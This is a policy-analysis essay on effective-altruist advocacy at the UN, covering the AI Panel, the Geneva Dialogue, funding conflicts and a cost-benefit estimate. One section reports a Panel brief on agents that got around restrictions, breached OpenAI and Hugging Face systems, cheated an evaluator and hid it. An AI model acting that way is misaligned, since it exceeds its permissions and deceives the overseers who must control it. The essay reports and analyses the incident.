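Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel smoothed these differences over, and that it warns about companies assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. Both criticisms seem right. They also suspect that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of the Panel's most prominent members. This is fair to ask, because the Panel doesn't explain how it chose its priorities, but most of the seven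 domains cover other subjects.

The ban on discussing military AI left another gap, because the Panel takes it to cover chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military. The Panel can therefore consider whether AI might help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it might help a government's weapons laboratory do so.

### Two days in Geneva

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. Estimates of attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts it above 3,000, with 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 outside organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a total of over 4,200 participants, with representatives from more than 170 countries. *Global Dialogue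 on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, gives around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries.

The best measure of how many governments took part is 163, the number of country delegations. The higher country figures may include places represented only by academics, companies or campaigners.

The Dialogue's clearest achievement is probably its turnout. The UN's advisory body had found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives. Even if every government absent from the Dialogue was one of those 118, more than 80 of the 118 had a delegation in Geneva.

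Judging by the programme, these governments discussed catastrophic risk much less than access and development. The Dialogue's stated aims, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, include helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides. On the first morning, the Panel had an hour to present its report, according to the schedule in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Three hours of speeches and discussion followed under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all". The afternoon opened with parallel sessions on AI's opportunities and on gaps between countries. Safe AI was one of four themes for the smaller discussions, according to Digital Watch's earlier *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

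Many developing countries wanted this emphasis. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, used its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) to ask for financing, measurable progress and help with AI skills. That is a reasonable priority for governments that can do little about how a Californian company trains its models but a good deal about their own schools and clinics, though it is very different from what the Simon Institute's funders had in mind.

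The co-chairs published their summary after the meeting. CADE lists its recurring themes as AI divides, skills and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation between countries and with outside groups, but does not list catastrophic risk. Discussions of cooperation may have touched on it, but a government could agree with every theme on CADE's list and still ignore the subject. The summary does not commit governments to anything, because they did not negotiate it.

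The United States and China came to the Dialogue with opposing positions. In February, China had voted for the Panel's members and the United States had voted against them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, which reviews the Dialogue and other meetings, concludes that the two countries are moving further apart.

This limits what the other governments can achieve on catastrophic risk. According to the Panel's figures, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. If every country except the United States and China had agreed on strict safety rules for its own developers, the rules would have covered about 12 per cent of that year's notable models, and probably few of the most powerful ones.

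### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks had got around restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the brief, the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

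The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio explains that researchers had long thought people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was capable enough to act on that goal, and ran somewhere with too little to stop it. He says all three conditions came together this time "in a real system, not a laboratory". The incident therefore partly fills the gap in the July report.

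The Panel draws two lessons from the incident. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, which companies can correct. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security may not be enough against such agents, because a sufficiently capable one might understand a safeguard and plan around it. The Panel therefore warns that the end of this incident doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable systems.

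Its members decline to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but they do not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. They note that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. This account describes the disagreement better than the July report did. It is also more cautious than Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes this century at one in six.

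The Panel's mandate does not allow it to make recommendations, so it describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage serious risks, for instance through incident reports and independent scrutiny. It also points out that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to spot every pattern. This strengthens the case for shared incident reports, which the Simon Institute requested in 2023 but governments left out of the resolution that created the Panel.

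The brief shows that the Panel can respond fairly quickly. In July it had suggested briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules, but it dealt with the breach first and published within three months of the incident. The brief's evidence came from the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Panel had no power to obtain more, so there might have been no brief if the companies had disclosed nothing.

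Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel blamed the wrong party. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, agents will take harmful shortcuts if a company gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its norms weakly. They prefer holding companies legally liable to seeking technical fixes, and they note that liability doesn't depend on accepting contested forecasts of catastrophe.

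They also object to language that makes software sound human. The Panel explains that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit their group.

The critics' objection to the language is reasonable. OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, but the Panel doesn't deny this, and the press release puts the security failures first. The two sides agree on more than the article suggests, because an agent that takes harmful shortcuts to reach its goal is close to what the Panel means by a misaligned agent.

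They differ mainly on the remedy. Liability gives a company a good reason to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for. But as the Panel notes, some losses would be too large for a single firm to cover. A company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that in court, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $50 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one. The case for other safeguards is therefore strongest for the disasters that most worry longtermists.

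The brief came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security; a photograph taken there accompanies Tucker and colleagues' article. *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes meetings in New York that week as overshadowed by the dangers of AI and by leaders' apparent unwillingness to do much about them. This is one participant's impression, but Rhodes was a senior adviser to Barack Obama and knows how such meetings usually go.

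It is unclear whether any government, company or UN body has changed a decision because of the brief. Any such effect would be hard to identify because the companies and METR had already made the main facts public. A government that tightened its rules in October might have been reacting to the breach rather than the brief. The best evidence would be a new rule or policy that cited the Panel's analysis.

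### Members' ties to funders

Four days after the Panel released the brief, the British news outlet Byline Times challenged the Panel's independence. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the Panel has "close ties" to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times exposed these ties.

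A shared donor is an indirect connection. If someone who invested in an AI company also pays for a Panel member's research, that is a matter of record. The claim that the money changed what the member wrote is an inference and needs separate evidence, such as a finding that the member softened or left out. An acknowledged conflict means that the UN should manage the risk of bias, but it does not show that the Panel's conclusions are wrong.

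Some effective altruist funders do have connections of this kind. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. When LawZero launched in 2025, its backers included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both also funders of the Simon Institute. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested in that round. All of this was public before Ahmed's article.

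It is unclear which way these connections would push the Panel. Warnings about loss of control could lead to rules that cost Anthropic money. They could also help it, if the rules were harder on smaller rivals or if the warnings made its products seem more powerful. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were worried about AI long before they supported LawZero, and by then Bengio had become one of the best-known scientists to share that worry, so the money probably didn't create his views. But donors can affect a debate by choosing whose work to support, and a Panel that reports to every government should tell them who funds its members.

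Employment by an AI company is a more direct conflict of interest than a shared donor. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Joëlle Barral, a senior research director at Google, among the members. The Panel benefits from her knowledge of how a leading company works, but she helps to assess an industry in which her employer is a major competitor. The rule that Morse and colleagues proposed in 2025 would have excluded current employees of AI companies.

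Governments required the AI Panel's members to disclose conflicts of interest but did not settle what should happen after a disclosure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the founding resolution set out no process for deciding the Panel's rules of procedure. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments avoided a similar arrangement for the AI Panel partly because they could not agree on detailed principles.

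Tucker and colleagues had asked in July for a standing committee on conflicts of interest and for rules about when members must step aside. They also pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. If the Panel had published such declarations with its first report, Ahmed's investigation would probably have been less damaging.

### Who could stop a model?

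In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. Tucker and colleagues report that the suspension lasted 18 days before the government reversed it.

| | AI Panel | AI Dialogue | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Clear: assess existing research on non-military AI | Clear: discuss AI governance | Export-control powers, with no statutory process designed for such cases |
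| Money and staff | Unpaid members, mostly borrowed staff, voluntary donations | No guaranteed budget | A national government's staff and budget |
| Independent information | Independent judgement, based on what companies and evaluators disclose | Mostly the Panel's report | Limited: by the Panel's account, government experts mainly see test data that developers choose to share |
| Authority to act | Can publish reports and briefs | Can hold discussions and publish a summary | Can make an American company withdraw a model |
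| Evidence of use | Presented its report to governments in Geneva; effect on decisions unclear | One meeting, with 163 delegations and no commitments | Took two models offline for 18 days |

The US government has far more authority because Anthropic is an American company and has to obey American law. No UN body has comparable power over a company. But the order also shows the problems with leaving such decisions to one country. Tucker and colleagues stress that officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion. Customers in other countries also lost access, though their governments had no formal say. The Panel warned of this kind of dependence when it said that most countries rely on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

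Tucker and colleagues fear that the Panel, by describing existing rules as inadequate, will encourage more such sudden interventions. This one came before the Panel's report, so the report cannot have encouraged it. Better shared evidence might even make such orders less arbitrary, because a government could cite an independent assessment when it suspended a model, and other countries could use the same assessment to object.

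For now, though, the US government has the most power over leading AI companies and is also the Panel's main opponent. Its officials could still read the Panel's work, and a brief on a breach at an American company is more relevant to them than most UN documents. But they have their own experts and little political reason to cite the Panel.

China, the other country with direct authority over several leading developers, supports the Panel. Chinese rules that drew on the Panel's findings would be important evidence that regulators use its work, but they might also make American officials more suspicious of the Panel.

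The Panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In its first report, the Panel also suggested that the UN could host a continuous forum for AI developers, governments and scientists. Such a forum could help other countries learn sooner about incidents like the Hugging Face breach, provided American companies agreed to take part.

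## How much did the advocates change, and was it worth the cost?

The advocates probably got some wording into UN documents, and the UN published a few things it would not have published without them. The evidence that they changed what governments agreed is weak, and no government is known to have changed a decision about a catastrophic risk because of their work. Nobody can show that the spending was worthwhile, but it may have been, because it was small and one good decision about a pandemic or an AI system could be worth more than a thousand times as much.

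### Four tests of influence

Researchers who study lobbying often compare what each group requested with what it got. This method is known to overstate a group's influence when the group asked for something that was going to happen anyway.

Four checks help show how much a group of advocates changed a text. The first is whether the group made its request before the wording appeared, because people often describe their aims after they know the result. The second is who else wanted the same thing. If thirty groups made a request, the text would probably look the same without any one of them. The third is whether somebody who helped to draft the text confirms the group's influence. This is the best evidence, though drafters may be polite to some groups and keen to deny the influence of others, as UN officials were in the weeks after FTX collapsed. The fourth is whether the wording was still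 there when governments adopted the text. If it was not, its author had little effect on the result.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's *SI OCA Plan* (July 2022) sets out what the institute wanted from each proposal in *Our Common Agenda*, which officials it was dealing with and how much effort it meant to spend. The plan helps with the first check because the institute wrote it to organise its own work, before governments had a draft of the Pact, the Declaration or the Compact.

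| Outcome | Did the request come first? | Who else wanted it? | Who confirms a link? | Did it last? | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Existential risk" in *Our Common Agenda* | Yes | Probably few for the term; many for future generations | The UN lists Ord's book among the drafters' references | In the Pact, but not the Declaration | Moderate for the term, weak for the proposals |
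| Disaster-reduction study | Yes | Others were pressing the same office | The office published it | In the officials' review; unclear in governments' text | Strong for the documents, weak for decisions |
| Definition of future generations | Yes | Guterres, human rights lawyers, foresight and youth groups | Unclear | Yes | Weak |
| AI Panel | Yes for the Future of Life Institute, no for the Simon Institute | Many, including the UN's own advisers | The UN credits its advisory body and the Compact | Yes, with a different design | Weak |

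The timing is consistent with the advocates having influenced *Our Common Agenda*. Ord published his argument in 2020, and according to one participant, researchers at existential-risk centres had been talking to UN officials for more than five years before the report appeared.

Other influences could well explain the rest of the report. Steven and Francuz record that Guterres invited eight young people, the UN Foundation's Next Generation Fellows, to inform his recommendations on young people and future generations. Richard Gowan told Lynch that the drafting team "genuinely believe this is a transformative change of perspective", so Guterres's officials had convictions of their own. They could also point to the pandemic. Governments are a less likely source, since the institute noted in July 2022 that no country had clearly come forward to champion the agenda. Ord therefore probably influenced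 the report's language about extinction more than its proposals.

The evidence is strongest for the disaster-reduction study because the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance wrote it. The study, for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), was already in the July 2022 plan. The institute says the official midterm review of the Sendai Framework, published in March 2023, refers to the study several times. The follow-up note was *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). Jenty Kirsch-Wood worked for UNDRR and another author for the International Science Council, so people inside both organisations were willing to put their names to the argument.

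Even here the institute may not deserve all the credit. One effective altruist thought that UNDRR had taken up existential risk largely because of someone at another organisation. It is also unclear whether the declaration that governments adopted at the end of the review used any of the institute's language. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–19 May 2023* (2023) emphasises the declaration's links to other international agendas, particularly on climate and biodiversity.

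In the plan, the institute asked that the Declaration on Future Generations cover catastrophic and existential risks and that "future generations" include people born "up to and beyond 2100". Governments adopted a definition with no end date and left out the risks. The institute had expected to spend only "low to medium" effort on this, and others were working on it too. Members of the foresight community who signed *The Pledge Network*, an initiative of the School of International Futures, called for an ambitious declaration and a well-resourced envoy. Our Future Agenda, a youth campaign that grew out of the UN Foundation's fellowship, mentions in *Summit of the Future* its own "guidance and research" for the co-facilitators. The Jamaican and Dutch diplomats who led the drafting could say which of these groups influenced the text, if any did.

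In its plan, the institute wanted the Compact to address the safety of "transformative AI" four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was not following a fashion. But it did not ask for a scientific panel then or in 2023, although the Future of Life Institute's consultation included that request. The United Nations traces the Panel to the Compact and to Guterres's advisory body, without crediting any outside group. Official histories normally leave out such credit, so the omission is weak evidence against the advocates' influence on the Panel.

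The surge of concern after ChatGPT and many governments' wish for a place where they could discuss AI at all explain the Panel much better. If the Simon Institute had closed in 2022, the UN would very probably still have created the Panel. The institute more likely affected details of the design in 2025, when it was briefing the diplomats who negotiated them, but those conversations were private.

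For both the Declaration and the Panel, governments met the requests that many people shared and mostly ignored those distinctive to the advocates, such as a mention of existential risk or a forum for AI auditors. One would expect this result if the advocates had little influence of their own, but also if they were useful members of a larger coalition. The available evidence can't show which was the case.

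Counting only the successes would also make the advocates look more effective than they were. In its plan, the institute reserved its highest level of effort for two other projects, the global risk report and the advisory board under Johnson Sirleaf and Löfven. The institute hoped that the risk report would describe existential risks accurately and replace the World Economic Forum's well-known annual survey. The UN instead published its own survey, which defined global risk without separating extinction from lesser harms.

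The plan was for Stauffer to contribute to the advisory board as a research fellow at the UN University's policy research centre, where his contact was Adam Day. Day later quoted Ord and cited the institute's note in his paper on the Summit. The institute had evidently reached a well-placed person, but because Day was Stauffer's contact, his paper is not independent evidence that the institute's ideas were spreading.

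### A break-even example

The calculation below uses guessed probabilities to illustrate what a donor would have to believe for the money to have been well spent.

The Simon Institute's disclosed dollar grants total about $3.6 million if the FTX money is counted in full. About two fifths of that came from Open Philanthropy. The total is only a rough measure of what the advocacy cost. It includes money that paid for courses and the 2026 grant, some of which is probably unspent, and it leaves out other groups' costs and the time of the diplomats the advocates met.

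The expected benefit of advocacy is the chance that it changed a text, multiplied by the chance that the changed text alters a real decision and by the value of that decision. Suppose the first chance is 10 per cent, the second is 1 per cent, and the decision is worth $5 billion, the value of cutting the risk of a $50 trillion pandemic by one in ten thousand. The expected benefit is then 0.1 × 0.01 × $5 billion, or $5 million.

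| | Chance that advocacy changed a text | Chance that the text alters a decision | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar spent | Value the decision needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 10% | 1% | $5 million | $1.39 | $3.6 billion |
| First chance ten times lower | 1% | 1% | $500,000 | $0.14 | $36 billion |
| Second chance ten times lower | 10% | 0.1% | $500,000 | $0.14 | $36 billion |
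| Both ten times lower | 1% | 0.1% | $50,000 | $0.01 | $360 billion |

On the starting guesses, the grants just about pay for themselves. If either chance is ten times lower, donors lose 86 cents of every dollar. If both are ten times lower, the grants break even only if the decision cuts the risk of that pandemic by about 0.7 percentage points. That would be a remarkable result for any policy, and especially for one that began with a phrase in a UN document.

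Nobody knows the second number, the chance that a changed text alters a real decision, and there is almost no evidence about it. The four tests give some idea of the first number, and economists can make rough estimates of the third. None of the four outcomes has led to a known decision. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, all four would fail 96 per cent of the time, and if each had a 0.1 per cent chance, 99.6 per cent of the time. Four outcomes are therefore too few to distinguish between these chances, although the grants would be worth their cost at 1 per cent and would lose most of their value at 0.1 per cent.

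The $5 billion figure leaves out everyone who would never live if humanity died out, and a longtermist might object that this makes it far too low. But counting those people would also multiply the benefits of vaccine research or lobbying in Washington, so it can't show that the UN is the better choice.

The table also leaves out the chance of doing harm. The institute warned in its plan that if the work failed, its key ideas might become "diluted, politicized, stigmatized", or be used for other people's purposes. If a one in a thousand chance of a good decision comes with an equal chance of an equally bad one, the expected benefit is zero.

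Nuño Sempere asked the institute for roughly this kind of estimate in 2022, and the institute's plan that July included an internal "impact and cost evaluation". If the institute published such an estimate with its own probabilities, donors would learn more than outsiders can work out for themselves.

### Two countries and a few companies

Most of the UN's members do not make advanced AI and have no power over the companies that do. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the UN's telecommunications agency showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such centres.

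Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, makes the fullest case against trying to steer AI from outside the United States and China. Middle powers are countries such as Britain, France or Japan, which matter in world politics but do not lead in AI. Leicht argues that people worried about AI safety have treated these countries mainly as ways to influence the United States and China. They have promoted laws like the EU's AI Act, lobbied governments to press Washington, and sought promises at the UN. He thinks this approach was always doubtful and is now hopeless. If a European rule seriously burdens an American company, the company can ask its own government to retaliate. The UN, in his view, has no real power over an issue when a major country objects.

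He also expects the approach to become less effective. Foreign rules work best when officials negotiate them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice, but AI is now too prominent for that.

Leicht's more original claim is that the effort does damage. Safety advocates in America have to answer the charge that they are importing European or international rules. Advocates elsewhere lose their own governments' trust if they seem willing to use national influence for a global cause. Because money and skilled people are scarce, he wants both to go towards helping middle powers with problems those countries can control, such as defending themselves against the misuse of AI and coping with its economic effects.

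Much of Leicht's argument is persuasive, particularly about treaties and red lines that Washington would have to accept. The American vote against the AI Panel's members and the order that took two Anthropic models offline support his view of where power lies. But the argument applies less well to the Panel, which reports evidence and cannot constrain anyone. Some of the Simon Institute's work also resembles what Leicht recommends, since a diplomat who learns about AI on a course in Geneva can help their government prepare for it. UN advocacy probably did little to cause American hostility, given that Washington was opposing the UN on many other subjects.

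Covi Franklin (2026), writing for effective altruists, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Franklin argues that the rift between the United States and its allies makes those allies more credible in Beijing, which used to see them as part of the American camp. They could agree with China on how to report and respond to AI incidents, and a US administration elected in 2028 might join an arrangement other major countries had already accepted. Franklin admits that this relies on "a heavy dose of hope". The plan also relies partly on compulsory rules for any company that wants access to middle powers' markets, the method Leicht thinks is failing. Cooperation on incidents looks more realistic, because a government can share a warning without slowing its own companies down.

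Camelli and de Mooij, whose work Norway funded, draw a different lesson from the concentration of power. They argue that rules written by a small group will suit that group, and that only the UN can bring everyone else into the discussion. They wanted the first two AI Dialogues to produce a single roadmap, with a common framework for testing the most advanced models and thresholds for when companies must disclose information. The first Dialogue produced no commitments, so the roadmap remains an idea. Their argument is a good reason for the UN to discuss AI but a weaker reason to expect results, because a government may accept a rule it considers legitimate, but that won't by itself make a company in another country follow it.

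### Words in place of action

A symbolic text could do harm if governments adopt it instead of acting. Research on human rights treaties offers some evidence for this. In a 2005 study of repression between 1976 and 1999, subtitled *The Paradox of Empty Promises*, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found that governments often ratified these treaties for show, and that their behaviour sometimes got worse afterwards. They also found that countries with stronger links to international civil society treated their people better, which suggests that the wider movement behind the treaties did some good.

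Beth Simmons was more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She found that treaties improved behaviour mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People there had a reason to demand their rights and some chance of getting them, and a treaty helped them sue, organise and put those rights on the political agenda.

Both studies concern binding treaties, so we should expect a declaration to achieve less. Simmons's explanation also fits future generations badly, because people who don't exist yet can't sue or organise. Living people have to do it for them, and the groups that do are few and small. This is probably a better reason for pessimism about the Declaration than its lack of legal force.

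The fear that words replaced action is less convincing in this case, because governments were doing little to begin with. It is hard to name one that was about to spend money on preventing engineered pandemics and adopted the Declaration instead. The more likely loss is time, since small missions may have spent weeks on paragraphs that committed nobody to anything, and the advocates could have done other work in those three years.

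The case for early norms is that officials repeat language once it has become respectable. As a small example, UNDRR used Guterres's 2021 sentence on existential risks to introduce its *Global Risk Dialogue*, an online event on the institute's "hazards with escalation potential". UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* goes further and places existential risk within the Sendai Framework, a reading that would let officials work on it without a new mandate. Language can make such work easier to start, but the work still needs funding.

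### Would the money do more in national capitals?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank active in Washington, is a useful comparison with the Simon Institute because they share a major donor. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists a grant of $828,049 to IAPS, a little over half the Simon Institute's grant. In its review of 2025, IAPS says two American bills incorporated its research. One drew on its work on verifying the location of advanced chips, and the other on its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the agency that enforces export controls.

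This too is an organisation's account of its own success, and a bill changes nothing until it becomes law. But the claim is much easier to check than most claims about the UN, because it links a particular proposal to a particular bill. If Congress passed either bill, officials would have a legal duty and a budget to carry it out, and a clause in the Declaration provides neither.

An extra dollar for AI advocacy, then, probably achieves more in Washington than in Geneva, at least if a competent group in Washington can use it. Competition makes this less certain. Technology companies can spend far more on lobbying in Washington than any charity, while an expert who offers to explain AI to a small country's mission to the UN may have few competitors. A new group in Washington might also duplicate existing work or lose its influence when the government changes.

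National work also leaves out people whom American policy affects, such as the foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June. No lobbying group in Washington had the job of speaking for Kenya or Brazil. Donors also have options besides national and UN work. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss AI risks. This approach targets the two countries that matter most and doesn't require agreement among the UN's 193 member states.

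The case for international work is stronger for pandemics than for AI. A new pathogen could emerge almost anywhere, so a country with weak surveillance can endanger all the others, and no single government has the control over this risk that Washington has over leading AI companies. Much of the international work, though, would be at the World Health Organization or under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Simon Institute moved towards AI and away from subjects for which the argument for working through the UN was arguably stronger.

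### Shared evidence and being ready

The best argument for the AI Panel comes from earlier scientific assessments. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared assessments of climate change, acid rain and other problems. They found that an assessment influenced people who thought it relevant to their own decisions, scientifically credible, and fair to their interests and values. The same report could influence some audiences and not others.

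Judged this way, the Panel is doing fairly well on relevance, because it published a brief on the Hugging Face breach while people were still arguing about it. Most governments presumably regard it as fair, since 117 of them voted for its members. Its credibility is less secure, for the reasons Tucker and colleagues gave when they criticised its account of its own independence. Its biggest problem is still the US government's hostility.

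Another difficulty is that the AI Panel may need people from AI companies to be useful, even though their presence weakens its claim to independence. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives technical panels much of the credit for the success of the ozone treaties. Industry engineers on those panels worked out which harmful chemicals companies could replace and how quickly, which let governments tighten the rules far faster than they had first planned. By analogy, this favours strict disclosure rules for company experts over excluding them.

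The remaining argument is about timing, because governments often act on a danger only after a crisis and then use whatever is available. They promised the Panel in September 2024, and it first met almost 18 months later. If they had waited until the July 2026 breach and then moved at the same speed, it would have first met around the beginning of 2028.

This advantage is real but modest so far. On the breach, the Panel contributed a shared official account more than new information. Governments can also move faster when frightened, as Guterres's food and energy group showed in 2022. And the Panel has no guaranteed budget, so it may not survive until a crisis comes.

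For a donor deciding now, the review of the Compact that begins in September 2027 is probably a better target than another declaration. Governments could use it to close the Panel, leave it as it is, or give it a regular budget and a way to receive reports of AI incidents. The advocates could publish their requests before the drafting starts and include some that nobody else is making. If governments adopted one of those, that would be much better evidence of the advocates' influence than anything from the past five years.
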